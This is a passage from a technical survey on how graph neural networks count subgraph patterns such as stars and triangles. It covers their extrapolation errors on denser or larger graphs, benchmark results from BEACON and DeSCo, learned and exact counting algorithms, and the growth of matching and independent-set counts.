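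For a given number of nodes, PPGN and FloydNet take the same number of steps at any density, because they handle every pair of nodes whether or not it has an edge. This is wasteful in sparse graphs but competitive in dense ones. At p = 1/2, a layer takes only twice as many steps as a layer of a subgraph GNN that runs on the whole graph. The number of nodes is what limits them, since doubling it multiplies the number of steps by eight. Memory can become the limit before running time does. A straightforward implementation of FloydNet stores a result for every triple of nodes, so Yu and colleagues wrote one that stores results only for pairs. At 256 nodes, it runs 61 times as fast and uses about a thirtieth of the memory. Even so, neither model can handle graphs with millions of nodes.

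## Tests on graphs denser or larger than the training graphs

A network that counts accurately on graphs similar to its training graphs can make very large errors on denser or larger ones, even when counting stars, which an MPNN can provably do. Several recent tests on such graphs concern step-by-step algorithms, and their results are relevant to counting only for what they show about aggregation.

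### A straight line against a fifth power

A node of degree d is the centre of d(d−1)(d−2)(d−3)(d−4)/120 five-leaf stars, which is 252 at degree 10 and 2,118,760 at degree 50. If the training graphs contain only degrees up to 10, sum aggregation still gives the correct degree at a node of degree 50, but the update function has to evaluate this fifth-degree polynomial far outside its training data.

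Update functions are often small networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. As a function of one number, the output of such a network consists of finitely many straight pieces, so it follows a straight line after the last bend. Training on degrees up to 10 provides no information about where to bend beyond 10. If the line rises by 210 per extra neighbour, the true increase from degree 10 to 11, the network predicts 252 + 40 · 210 = 8,652 stars at degree 50, which is too low by a factor of about 245. That increase is already outside the training range. The last increase inside it, from degree 9 to 10, is only 126, and a line with that slope gives a prediction that is too low by a factor of about 400.

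The factor depends strongly on the size of the pattern. Each line below again uses the true increase from degree 10 to 11:

| Leaves | Stars at degree 10 | Stars at degree 50 | Straight line at degree 50 | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 1,225 | 445 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 120 | 19,600 | 1,920 | 10 |
| 4 | 210 | 230,300 | 5,010 | 46 |
| 5 | 252 | 2,118,760 | 8,652 | 245 |

Errors at a few nodes can make the total count for a graph wrong. One node of degree 50 is the centre of about as many five-leaf stars as 8,400 nodes of degree 10 combined, so almost all of the error in the total comes from the hubs.

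A test graph can have degrees outside the training range because it is denser or because it is larger. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with 101 nodes, raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the average degree from 10 to 50. Keeping p at 0.1 and increasing the number of nodes to 501 does the same. If degrees don't grow with the graph, as in molecules, size alone doesn't make stars harder to count. A network with correct local counts only has to add more of them, and a sum readout does this for any number of nodes.

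With several layers, a network's output need not grow linearly with degree. If all nodes have degree d and start in the same state, each layer with sum aggregation can multiply the states by d, so five layers can produce a term in d⁵, as when they count five-step walks. Training on graphs with small degrees constrains the coefficient of this term only loosely, but at degree 50 the term dominates the others. A deep network can therefore predict counts that are too high as well as too low.

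Keyulu Xu and colleagues studied how ReLU networks behave outside their training range in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2021). Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, cite that work for the point that extrapolation relies on building the nonlinear parts of a task into the architecture or the input features. Logarithms show how much this can matter for stars. The curve for five-leaf stars approaches a straight line with slope 5 when the logarithm of the count is plotted against the logarithm of the degree. A network that continues the line through degrees 10 and 11 on this plot predicts about 7.0 million stars at degree 50, which is too high by a factor of 3.3. If only the count is put on a logarithmic scale, a straight line means that every extra neighbour multiplies the count by 462/252, or 1.83, and the prediction at degree 50 is too high by a factor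 of four million.

### Counting at a new density

An early test measured counting directly. Campi, Gosch and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks on Erdős–Rényi graphs with 10 nodes and p = 0.3 and tested them on graphs with 10 nodes and p = 0.8. They used PPGN and I²-GNN, which are both stronger than MPNNs, and did not put an MPNN through this test. The task was to predict induced counts. The table gives the mean absolute errors on the dense graphs, next to the average counts that follow from the edge probabilities:

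| Pattern | Average count, p = 0.3 | Average count, p = 0.8 | PPGN, error at p = 0.8 | I²-GNN, error at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 3.2 | 61 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Diamond | 2.1 | 83 | 20 | 6.8 |
| Four-clique | 0.15 | 55 | 7.9 | 21 |
| Four-cycle | 2.5 | 10 | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| 3-star | 7.8 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 |

When Campi and colleagues trained the same architectures on dense graphs, the errors were at most 0.3 for every pattern. So both architectures can closely approximate these counts on dense graphs, and the errors in the table come from training on sparse ones.

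Larger target counts explain some of this. At least 85% of the sparse graphs contain no four-clique, whereas the dense graphs contain 55 on average. But induced 3-stars become rarer as density rises, and PPGN's error on them is still higher than the 3.4 that a model would get by always predicting 0.

PPGN's error for triangles on the dense graphs is 3.0. A model that only counts edges, and extends the sparse graphs' rate of 0.72 triangles per extra edge to the dense graphs, predicts about 19 triangles where there are 61. PPGN does far better, so it has evidently learned something about triangles that carries over. However, a linear edge-counting model fitted to the dense graphs would be off by only about 2 triangles. PPGN is less accurate than this at an unfamiliar density, even though it has the power of 3-WL.

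Campi and colleagues also retrained only the last layers of each trained network on dense graphs. These layers turn one vector for the whole graph into a number. PPGN's error on triangles fell from 3.0 to 0.06 and I²-GNN's from about 3.3 to 0.2. For triangles, four-cycles and diamonds, the errors were still roughly ten times as high as after full training on dense graphs, so Campi and colleagues conclude that the vectors do not reach their theoretical power. That conclusion is reasonable, but retraining the last layers removed 98% of PPGN's triangle error, and rounding would usually correct the rest. Most of the triangle error therefore came from converting the vector into a number outside the range seen in training.

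In another experiment, they searched for small changes to a graph that make a correct network wrong. They trained both architectures on 30-node graphs with three communities, chose test graphs for which the rounded prediction was correct, and added or removed edges one at a time to increase the error. An attack succeeded if the rounded prediction became wrong and the error more than doubled. They allowed changes to between 1% and 25% of the average number of edges, and recalculated the true count after every change.

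Their summary score is the success rate averaged over this range, where 1 means every attack succeeds with the smallest budget. For triangles it was 0.18 for PPGN and 0.20 for I²-GNN, but for four-cycles it was 0.95 and 0.88. When the changes had to preserve the true count, no attack on I²-GNN's triangle counts succeeded, but the four-cycle scores were still 0.92 for PPGN and 0.76 for I²-GNN. Limited expressive power could explain PPGN's errors on four-node patterns, since 3-WL cannot count them as induced subgraphs in general. It does not explain I²-GNN's errors, because according to Campi and colleagues that model can count any pattern of that size.

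These scores don't measure how wrong the predictions were, since an attack can succeed with an error just above 0.5. The attacks also partly reproduced the effect of density, as the altered graphs tended to have more edges than the originals even when the true count had to stay the same.

### Sums and means when the degree changes

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi compared sums and means directly, using breadth-first search instead of counting. The search starts at one node and, in every step, marks all neighbours of the marked nodes. This only requires checking whether each node has at least one marked neighbour. Their network applies the same message-passing layer once per step and keeps a hidden state for every node between steps. They trained it on graphs with at most 16 nodes, where the median node had 5 neighbours. The test graphs included chains of 32 and 64 cliques, in which every node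 has 15 to 18 neighbours.

They trained each version from 23 random seeds under two training rules, one that computes gradients through all steps of the search and one that cuts them off after each step. With means, all seeds passed under both rules. With sums, 15 of 23 failed when the gradients ran through all steps and 10 of 23 failed when they were cut off, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither version received the degree as an input, so the two differed only in aggregation. All 46 sum networks were exact on sparse mazes where the search takes about 400 steps, so the length of the search did not cause the failures. Of the 25 failing networks, 10 marked nodes too early, 14 marked them too late or never, and one did both.

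A sum over 15 neighbours is about three times as large as a typical sum in training. To test whether this caused the failures, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi replaced sums in the trained networks with five times the mean, as if every node had five neighbours. When they did this only for the hidden states, 15 of the 25 failing networks became exact and one of the 21 working ones failed. When they also did it for the marks, 17 of the failing networks became exact. But 12 networks failed when the factor was seven instead of five, although more than 5% of the nodes in training had at least seven neighbours. The size of the sums is clearly a large part of the explanation, but not all of it.

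They also trained a version of GIN from the benchmark that supplied their task. That version takes the maximum over neighbours, and it made premature marks in three of the seven seeds that had learned the small graphs. When they replaced the maximum with a sum, seven seeds again learned the small graphs, and all seven made premature marks. The comparison is weak because only four seeds had learned the small graphs under both versions. There is also a theoretical reason for concern about sums. According to Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, Solveig Wittig and colleagues note in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) that unnormalised sums can violate the conditions under which MPNNs provably extrapolate.

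Means are not safe either if the network receives the degree separately. In the main version of the network, each node's input included its degree divided by eight. In training, 99% of nodes had a degree of at most 11 and none exceeded 15. On random graphs with 800 nodes, the share of nodes for which this network found the correct predecessor in the search fell steeply with density:

| Average degree | 9 | 13 | 17 | 25 | 33 |
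|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predecessors | 99.9% | 88.4% | 53.2% | 26.1% | 26.1% |

Naming the neighbour with the lowest number is right for 22% to 28% of nodes, so the last two results are no better than a guess. The search takes only three to five steps in these graphs, so errors have little time to build up. Networks trained without the degree input were exact at every density. The original networks were also exact when Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi fixed that input at 8 for all nodes during the test.

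These remedies don't work for counting. A network can run breadth-first search without using a node's degree, but the number of stars at a node depends only on its degree. Taking means or fixing the degree input would therefore remove the information that the count requires.

Another remedy was to add 200 dense graphs to the 6,000 training graphs. This removed every failure of the main network, even on test graphs with degrees about twice as high as any in the added graphs. In breadth-first search, a higher degree should not change the update, so a network that has learned to ignore degree is right at any density. A star count keeps rising with degree, so adding dense graphs would help with the degrees they contain, but a ReLU update would still continue in a straight line beyond them.

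Gilad Yehudai and colleagues described the general problem in 2021. If degrees change with the size of the graph, there are weights that fit small graphs perfectly but fail on large ones. Training on small graphs alone cannot rule those weights out.

### Errors from many neighbours

A sum also adds up small errors in the messages. Suppose a node has 50 neighbours, one of them is red, and the network should count the red ones. If each of the other 49 neighbours contributes 0.02 instead of 0, the result is 1.98 instead of 1. With five neighbours, the same error would give 1.08, which still rounds to 1.

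*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues, 2026) tested a task where nodes pass on a message of a few bits. In complete graphs with 3 to 15 nodes, all nodes but one started with the message, and the last one had to receive it. The network was exact at every size when each node rounded its output to 0 or 1 before sending it. When nodes rounded only after summing their neighbours' values, accuracy fell as the number of nodes increased, because negative values from other neighbours could cancel a correct 1. Without any rounding, errors also built up from step to step.

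A different problem appeared on star graphs. One leaf held a single bit, and the centre had to store a 1 in its register once the bit arrived. The centre has a separate slot for each neighbour's message, and the training data contain one instruction per slot, each of which sets the same register to 1. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues call this overlap a collision. The value in the register should be positive, but it fell quickly as the star grew. From nine nodes onwards it was zero or negative, so the message was lost. In an alternative design, each slot sets its own bit, these bits pass the signal along a chain, and only the last one writes to the register. This design worked on stars of up to 20 nodes, the largest tested, but needed more steps.

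This test shows that a high degree can make a local rule harder to learn even when the training data cover that degree. It did not go outside the training range, because the number of training instructions grew with the star, and it did not involve counting, because the centre only has to notice a single message. In the same paper, Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues prove that their architecture can learn to pass messages exactly on graphs with any number of nodes, as long as no degree exceeds a fixed limit D. The proof averages many separately trained networks, and the number of networks it requires grows with the fourth power of D, already reaching the thousands for limits below 10.

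Errors can also grow when a network repeatedly uses its own output as input. In *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) trained networks to predict how the states of 50 nodes change in one time step, then had them predict 32 steps in a row. On graphs with a few hubs, generated by preferential attachment, the median squared error was 6.5 billion for a GCN and 0.0002 for a general MPNN of the kind Gilmer and colleagues describe. The GCN's error also rose with density. On Erdős–Rényi graphs, it was 0.22 at p = 0.02, 119 at p = 0.05 and about 2 × 10³¹ at p = 0.2, while the errors of two other architectures stayed below 0.001.

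This result does not establish a general rule about density, because Song and Cai list no divergence on the complete graph, the densest of all. Their list is not fully reliable, however, since it also shows no divergence on star graphs, for which they elsewhere report an error too large to record. Their standard formula for a GCN passes the states through a function whose values stay between −1 and 1, which would make such errors impossible, so the network that diverged must have been built differently. The experiment tested forecasts of node states, but its main lesson for counting is that two networks can behave completely differently on the same graphs because of how they weight neighbours.

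### Larger test graphs in a general benchmark

*GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a broad benchmark for learning on graphs, includes 21 datasets for seven classic graph algorithms, each at three levels of difficulty. The test sets contain larger graphs than the training sets, drawn from a different distribution. MPNNs and graph transformers did well overall, but Stoll and colleagues found that they still extrapolated imperfectly to new sizes and distributions. These tasks require the networks to reproduce the results of algorithms, so the scores do not measure how well the networks would count patterns.

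The benchmark also includes a density shift from real data. In a dataset from the social network Bluesky, an edge means that one user quoted, replied to or reposted another, and the task is to predict how much response a user's future posts will get. Edges accumulate over time, so the test graph is denser than the training graph. Networks that used the edges still did better than those that ignored them. On the graph of quotes, for example, an improved version of GIN had a mean absolute error of 0.74, compared with 0.78 for a network that used only each user's own posts. The users and their posts changed over the same period, so these results do not isolate the effect of density.

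## Benchmarks on real networks with large counts

Real networks differ in size, density and how unevenly their edges are distributed. A pattern that occurs once in one graph may occur millions of times in another. BEACON, a benchmark by Najafi and colleagues, tests counting methods on such graphs. It contains 26,435 graphs from two public collections, including molecules, proteins and social networks. For each graph, Najafi and colleagues computed exact subgraph and induced counts of all patterns with up to five nodes, both for the whole graph and for every node.

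Six of their test sets contain 1,200 graphs each, with at most 500 nodes per graph. The sets differ in their limits on what the benchmark calls average and maximum degree:

| "Average degree" | Maximum degree 100 | No maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.5 | Set 1 | Set 2 |
| 1.5 to 5 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
| 5 to 10 | Set 5 | Set 6 |

The limits in the left column are probably edges per node, which is how the benchmark defines density elsewhere. Any connected graph with more than four nodes has an average degree above 1.5, so reading the limits literally, as average degrees, would exclude practically every molecule from Sets 1 and 2. If they are edges per node, graphs in Set 5 have average degrees between 10 and 20. In a graph with 500 nodes, that is only 2% to 4% of the possible edges.

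Najafi and colleagues compared their four training regimes on Set 1. The zero-shot models were not very accurate, and their accuracy varied strongly between patterns. Brief fine-tuning helped, and on average it worked better than equally brief training from scratch. Najafi and colleagues chose the fine-tuned models for their main comparison.

### One pattern in four sets

That comparison covers pattern 13 of 29. If the list runs from small patterns to large ones, pattern 13 has five nodes, because there are only two connected patterns with three nodes and six with four. The plain GNN is GIN, the MPNN with sum aggregation. GNNAK and IDGNN are subgraph GNNs, so they are more expressive. Motivo, an algorithm from 2019, needs no training and estimates counts by sampling. The table gives the Q-errors:

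| Method | Set 1 (sparse, degrees up to 100) | Set 2 (sparse, any degree) | Set 3 (denser, degrees up to 100) | Set 5 (densest, degrees up to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSCo | 1.93 | 1.39 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| PPGN | 1.02 | 4.01 | 1.39 | 1.64 |
| IDGNN | 4.45 | 26.48 | 1.12 | 1.76 |
| Plain GNN | 8.33 | 24.63 | 7.69 | 2.23 |
| I²-GNN | 5.01 | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory |
| GNNAK | 4,308 | 7,613 | 173 | 1,439 |
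| ESC-GNN | 29,220 | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory |
| Motivo | 109 | 470 | 2.43 | 1.13 |

GNNAK and ESC-GNN have the two largest errors on Set 1, although both are more expressive than the plain GNN. PPGN is also more expressive, and it is almost exact on Set 1. However, ESC-GNN's fine-tuned predictions are close to the true counts for pattern 11, which is also in Set 1. Najafi and colleagues found that ESC-GNN needs about 1,000 epochs to stabilise, so a short fine-tuning run may have ended too early.

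A few graphs can produce averages this large. Set 1 has 200 test graphs. If a model were perfect on 199 of them and estimated 0.001 where the true count was 860, its average Q-error would be about 4,300. Some papers avoid this by replacing every value below 1 with 1 before they compute the Q-error, which would reduce the average in this example to 5.3. Najafi and colleagues give no such rule, so some of the large errors may come from estimates close to zero.

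Najafi and colleagues conclude in their abstract that learned methods are often inaccurate on small, dense graphs. The plain GNN doesn't fit that description. Among the three sets with a degree limit, its error is lowest on the densest, at 2.23, and it is eleven times as high on Set 2, which is sparse but has no degree limit. Motivo's error also falls steeply as density rises, probably because a sampler seldom finds rare patterns and small counts produce large Q-errors. Only PPGN gets steadily worse from Set 1 to Set 3 to Set 5. When Najafi and colleagues plotted the errors on individual graphs, most methods did worse on larger and denser ones, but the researchers noted exceptions for the plain GNN and ESC-GNN.

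Hubs could explain the high errors on Set 2. A node of degree 100 is the centre of 3.9 million four-leaf stars, and a node of degree 499 is the centre of 2.6 billion. But the sets probably also differ in graph size. PPGN's running time depends only on the number of nodes, and it took 1,410 minutes to train on Set 2, compared with 636 on Set 1 and 446 on Set 5. Najafi and colleagues attribute the long training times on Set 2 to its density, although by their own limits it is sparser than Set 3. Larger graphs are a more likely reason, and they could also explain part of the error.

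### Stars

Star counts are a better test of the cause, because an MPNN can provably compute them from the degrees. BEACON names stars by their number of nodes, so its "5-star" has four leaves. The results are probably for Set 1, the only set on which ESC-GNN and I²-GNN did not run out of memory:

| Method | Q-error, two leaves | Q-error, three leaves | Q-error, four leaves | Mean absolute error, four leaves |
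|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSCo | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 44,000 |
| PPGN | 1.65 | 1.20 | 2.18 | 28,000 |
| I²-GNN | 1.65 | 1.25 | 2.42 | 5,100 |
| GNNAK | 1.93 | 1.24 | 2.46 | 24,000 |
| IDGNN | 1.64 | 1.25 | 2.47 | 120,000 |
| Motivo | 1.23 | 1.72 | 4.97 | 110,000 |
| Plain GNN | 1.84 | 1.64 | 10.0 | 190,000 |
| ESC-GNN | 4,300 | 39,000 | 2.1 million | 30 million |

The plain GNN's Q-error of 10 on four-leaf stars therefore does not come from limited expressiveness. The theorem covers subgraph counts, not induced counts, and Najafi and colleagues do not specify which they use, but the difference is too small to explain the error. In a graph with 500 nodes, 750 edges and a hub of degree 100, at most 13% of the pairs of the hub's neighbours can share an edge, so at least about a third of the hub's four-leaf stars are induced. Confusing the two counts would change the hub's count by a factor of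 about three at most. A more likely cause is the update function, which has to follow a fourth-degree polynomial in the node's degree for degrees up to 100, while most nodes in these graphs have very few neighbours.

ESC-GNN predicts counts that are impossible for these graphs. A graph with at most 750 edges and no degree above 100 contains at most 74,250 two-leaf stars, but ESC-GNN's mean absolute error on this pattern is 1.3 million. Always predicting 0 would have reduced that error by a factor of at least 17.

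The methods also rank differently under the two measures of error. I²-GNN has by far the lowest absolute error on four-leaf stars, about a ninth of DeSCo's, but its Q-error is almost twice DeSCo's. It is presumably accurate on the few graphs with very large counts and less accurate on the many with small counts.

### Many small counts instead of a large one

DeSCo has the lowest Q-errors for stars and is never far off on pattern 13. Fu and Wang (2023), in *DeSCo*, designed it so that the network never has to predict the count for a whole graph:

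1. Number the nodes at random and assign each copy of the pattern to its highest-numbered node.
2. For each node v, extract the part of the graph that lies within four steps of v and contains no node with a higher number than v.
3. Have a neural network predict how many copies in this part contain v.
4. Correct these predictions with a small second network that compares adjacent nodes, and add them up.

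Correct local predictions add up to the correct total because each copy belongs to exactly one node. In the earlier example, a fourth node D is attached to node C of the triangle A, B, C. If the nodes are numbered in alphabetical order, the triangle belongs to C, and the two induced three-node paths, A–C–D and B–C–D, both belong to D.

The local counts vary much less than the totals. In ENZYMES, a collection of protein graphs, the widest range for any of the 29 patterns is 1,773 for the totals and 288 for the local counts. The local network also treats edges that lie in a triangle differently from other edges, which makes it more expressive than an MPNN. Fu and Wang trained it on 1,827 synthetic graphs and then applied it unchanged to eight real datasets.

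When they removed the partition and trained the network to predict totals, the errors rose sharply. On IMDB-BINARY, a collection of social networks, the normalised squared error for five-node patterns rose from 0.45 to 3.5 × 10¹⁴. Limited expressiveness cannot explain an error so far above 1. On the small molecules of the MUTAG collection, the error for three-node patterns rose only from 0.018 to 0.60.

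IMDB-BINARY is dense by either definition. Its graphs have on average 20 nodes and 97 edges, which is about five edges per node and half of all possible edges. Fu and Wang describe DeSCo as robust on such graphs, but their own results are mixed:

| Patterns | DeSCo, MUTAG | Motivo, MUTAG | DeSCo, IMDB-BINARY | Motivo, IMDB-BINARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nodes | 0.0022 | 0.29 | 0.0085 | 0.027 |
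| 4 nodes | 0.00075 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.039 |
| 5 nodes | 0.0060 | 1.2 | 0.45 | 0.050 |

DeSCo does far better than the sampler on the sparse molecules. But on the dense social networks, its error is five times the sampler's for four-node patterns and nine times for five-node patterns. A sampler does well when a pattern is common, and a regression model has the most difficulty with the largest counts.

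Plain networks did worse than DeSCo on the dense graphs even with the partition. When Fu and Wang replaced the local network with GIN or ID-GNN, the normalised squared errors on IMDB-BINARY were between 1.0 and 1.1 for every pattern size, no better than always predicting the average. For five-node patterns, both networks had a mean absolute error of 2,600, and so did DIAMNet, an architecture that works on whole graphs. The three errors most likely match because all three networks predicted almost no copies.

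The choice of training graphs made an even larger difference. Fu and Wang trained DeSCo on MUTAG, whose graphs have about 18 nodes and 1.1 edges per node, and tested it on MSRC-21, whose graphs are made from images and have about 78 nodes and 2.5 edges per node. The normalised squared error for three-node patterns was 11. With the synthetic training graphs, which cover a wide range of sizes and densities, the error was 0.0025.

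### Predicting the logarithm

If counts range from zero to millions, a common remedy is to predict the logarithm of the count. Fu and Wang use

$$y=\log_2(c+1)$$

for a count c, and convert the network's output back with 2^y − 1. Counts of 0, 1 and 1,000,000 become 0, 1 and 19.9. An error of 1 in y roughly doubles or halves the count at any scale, so a graph with a hundred copies matters as much in training as one with a million. Minimising this error comes close to minimising the Q-error.

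However, errors in y grow exponentially when the network converts y back to a count. On Cora, a citation network with 2,700 nodes, the largest true count is 33 million, so y should be at most 25. Without the partition, the mean absolute error for five-node patterns was 1.6 × 10³⁰, which requires an output of about 100. Fu and Wang describe the logarithmic scale only for two rival networks, but errors this large suggest that they used it here too. An output four times too high on that scale made the count more than 10²² times too high.

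Such errors are likely on large graphs if the network sums its node states. When a graph doubles in size and its degrees stay the same, the number of stars doubles, so y should rise by about 1, but a sum readout doubles it. An MPNN that could extrapolate the count itself perfectly therefore overestimates its logarithm more and more as the graph grows.

Logarithms also change the best answer when a network cannot tell graphs apart. Suppose one graph contains 10 copies of a pattern and another 1,000, and the network must give the same answer for both. Minimising the squared error of the counts gives 505, with Q-errors of 50 and 2. Minimising the squared error of the logarithms gives about 104, with Q-errors of about 10 for both, but the two estimates add up to 208, while the true total is 1,010. Logarithmic targets therefore work well for a single count but are risky when local counts have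 to be added up, as in DeSCo.

### Patterns with up to 32 nodes

Graph databases also need estimated counts, for example to choose the order of a query's steps. Here the data graph is fixed and the patterns vary. The nodes carry labels that must also match, and patterns can have up to 32 nodes. *Graph Neural Networks for Databases* (2025) describes several learned estimators. LSS splits the pattern into smaller parts, NeurSC combines a network that works within each graph with one that links the pattern to the data graph, and LearnSC works in five phases, from decomposition to aggregation.

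Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Accurate Subgraph Counting*, built their estimator FlowSC around the recursive formula for tree homomorphisms, which an MPNN can compute exactly. An ordinary algorithm first lists the data nodes that could match each pattern node and rules out as many as it can. FlowSC then picks one pattern node as the root and arranges the others in levels by distance from it. Messages travel once from the outermost level to the root, as in the formula. The formula does not cover the effect of edges outside a tree or the rule that two pattern nodes cannot share a data node, so an attention mechanism between the pattern and the data graph has to learn both.

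FlowSC also trains on relative errors. Its loss is the Q-error with values below 1 replaced by 1, and during pre-training Guo and colleagues add the squared difference of the logarithms. On Yeast, a network with 3,112 nodes, the average Q-error for 32-node patterns was 26 for FlowSC, 823 for NeurSC, 2,172 for LSS and 16,109 for LearnSC. All except LSS tended to overestimate small counts and underestimate large ones. Regression models often do this when their input doesn't determine the answer, because predictions near the average are then safest.

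The same tendency to stay near the average can make a model look good when many test patterns have identical counts, as they do in the test on WordNet, a network of words. FlowSC's average Q-error for 20-node patterns there was 13, while that of the sampler FaSTest was above a billion because FaSTest often found no match. FaSTest did better on HPRD, a network of protein interactions, where its Q-error was close to 1 and FlowSC's was 4.5.

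High degrees also make training data scarce. Guo and colleagues could use only patterns that an exact algorithm had counted within 30 minutes. For the dataset Human, where the average degree is 37, that left 176 patterns with four nodes, 46 with twelve, 21 with sixteen and only seven with twenty. FlowSC became less accurate at twelve and sixteen nodes, and Guo and colleagues dropped the twenty-node patterns. Because of the time limit, the tests also exclude patterns that the exact algorithm was too slow to count, although those are the patterns for which people need an estimate.

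A year later, the same first author published *Algebraic Subgraph Counting* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents ASC, a method that uses no learning. ASC approximates the number of homomorphisms with matrix operations, then uses sampling only to estimate the share of these maps that send different pattern nodes to different data nodes. On average it was more than ten times as accurate as FlowSC and about as fast, though FlowSC did better on WordNet. On Human, ASC beat every learned method but did slightly worse than FaSTest.

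### A target between −1 and 1

Vieira, Silva and Ribeiro (2025), in *Studying and Improving Graph Neural Network-based Motif Estimation*, propose not to predict counts at all. Researchers often count patterns to find motifs, which are patterns that occur more often than chance would suggest. To measure this, they compare the graph with random graphs in which the edges are rewired but the degrees stay the same. If pattern i has an induced count of c_i in the graph, and its counts in the random graphs have mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i, then

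$$z_i=\frac{c_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad s_i=\frac{z_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j z_j^2}}$$

The sum covers all connected patterns with the same number of nodes. The values s_i form the significance profile, and each lies between −1 and 1 whatever the graph's size. Vieira and colleagues train one network to predict the profile for all eight connected patterns with three or four nodes. Users then don't have to generate random graphs and count the patterns in them, but they cannot recover the counts from the profile.

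Vieira and colleagues justify this partly by claiming that the possible counts grow super-exponentially with the size of the graph. The number of different graphs does grow that fast, but a graph with n nodes contains at most n⁴ copies of a four-node pattern, so the counts they consider grow at most polynomially. That range is still very wide for a regression model, so the case for a bounded target does not depend on super-exponential growth.

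They also suggest that predicting profiles directly might avoid the limits that apply to counting. The task's difficulty depends on the random graphs used for comparison. In the extreme case where every "random" graph is a copy of the original, all deviations are zero and the task is trivial.

Fixing the degrees, however, removes what an MPNN does best from the comparison. Every rewired graph has the same number of two-leaf stars, so each triangle above the expected number means three fewer induced three-node paths. The two z values are therefore equal in size and opposite in sign. After normalisation, the profile for three-node patterns is always 0.71 for triangles and −0.71 for paths, or the reverse, so it shows only whether triangles are more or less common than expected from the degrees.

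An MPNN cannot determine this in general. In the two triangles and the ring of six, every node has degree 2, so both graphs are compared with the same random graphs. There are 70 ways to connect six numbered nodes so that each has degree 2. Ten of these form two triangles and 60 form a ring, so the average number of triangles is 0.29. The correct value for triangles is 0.71 for the two triangles and −0.71 for the ring. An MPNN must give the same answer for both, and its best answer is 0.

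The new target thus solves the problem of scale but not of expressiveness. On large dense random graphs, an MPNN can predict triangle counts well from the degrees alone, but the part of the count that degrees predict contributes nothing to the profile. Vieira and colleagues found that models limited to the power of colour refinement predicted profiles with limited precision, though the predictions still roughly indicated which kind of random process could have generated a network.

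### Exact algorithms and when to use an estimate

Every pattern in BEACON can be counted without a neural network. ESCAPE, published in 2017, counts all patterns with up to five nodes exactly, and EVOKE, published in 2020, does the same for each node. Both use formulas tailored to particular patterns, like the one that computes the number of three-edge paths from degrees and triangles, so they don't have to list every copy. Counting stars takes only one pass over the degrees. Finding all triangles in a graph with m edges takes time at most proportional to m^1.5, or about 350,000 steps for 5,000 edges, the most that a graph in Set 5 can have.

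Papers on learned methods can make exact counting look harder than it is. Fu and Wang report that VF2, an algorithm that searches for every copy individually, failed to count five-node paths within a week in a network with 19,000 nodes. They did not compare DeSCo with ESCAPE. Najafi and colleagues note that earlier papers tested learned methods against only a few algorithms, which may not have been the best available. From their own benchmark, they report that algorithms excel on very large graphs but struggle with patterns of more than six nodes, and that learned methods can handle larger patterns. However, they did not test any pattern with more than five nodes.

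Exact methods have also become faster. *Fast Local Subgraph Counting* (Li and Yu, 2024) presents SCOPE, which was designed to run on a single processor core. SCOPE breaks a pattern into smaller ones arranged in a tree, counts those, and combines the results, so it does not have to list the copies of the whole pattern. *Efficient GPU-Accelerated Local Subgraph Counting* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to graphics processors and gives exact counts for every node. The main obstacle was memory, because SCOPE needs space proportional to the size of the graph for each task, and a graphics processor runs thousands of tasks at once. He and colleagues compress the intermediate results and restart a task when its table is full. Their version is up to 35 times as fast as SCOPE on many processor cores, and it cut the time for a graph with about a million nodes from days to about 20 minutes.

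Some combinations of pattern and graph still take too long to count exactly. Guo and colleagues ran two leading exact algorithms on a 32-node clique pattern and a graph that was itself a 32-node clique, with the same label on every node. Neither finished within two hours. The graph contains only one copy of the pattern, but these programs count the ways to map the pattern's nodes onto the graph's, and there are 32!, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵. ASC finished in seven seconds and was off by a factor of two.

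A learned estimate is therefore worth considering only when the pattern is too large for exact algorithms and so rare that samplers miss it. There must also be exact counts of similar patterns to train on, and the application must tolerate large errors. Choosing the order of steps in a database query can tolerate them, because a rough estimate may be enough to rank the options. Even then, training takes so long that the model has to be used for many queries to justify it. On Friendster, a social network with 1.8 billion edges, FlowSC needs 15 passes through its training data at about 24 hours each. An exact algorithm that takes two hours per pattern could count about 180 patterns in that time.

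## Experiments with counts that grow exponentially: matchings, independent sets and satisfying assignments

Counts of small patterns grow at most polynomially with the number of nodes. Other counts can grow exponentially, because each object counted can involve every node of the graph:

- A perfect matching is a set of edges that covers every node exactly once, such as a way to split a class into pairs of friends.
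- An independent set is a set of nodes with no edges among them. The empty set counts as one.
- A satisfying assignment sets every variable of a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Counting them is also known as model counting.

In a complete graph with 20 nodes, the first node has 19 possible partners, the next unpaired node has 17, and so on, which gives 19 · 17 · 15 · … · 1 = 654,729,075 perfect matchings. With 100 nodes, there are about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸. Adding edges to a graph can only raise its number of matchings and lower its number of independent sets. A graph with 20 nodes and no edges has no perfect matchings but 1,048,576 independent sets, while the complete graph with 20 nodes has only 21.

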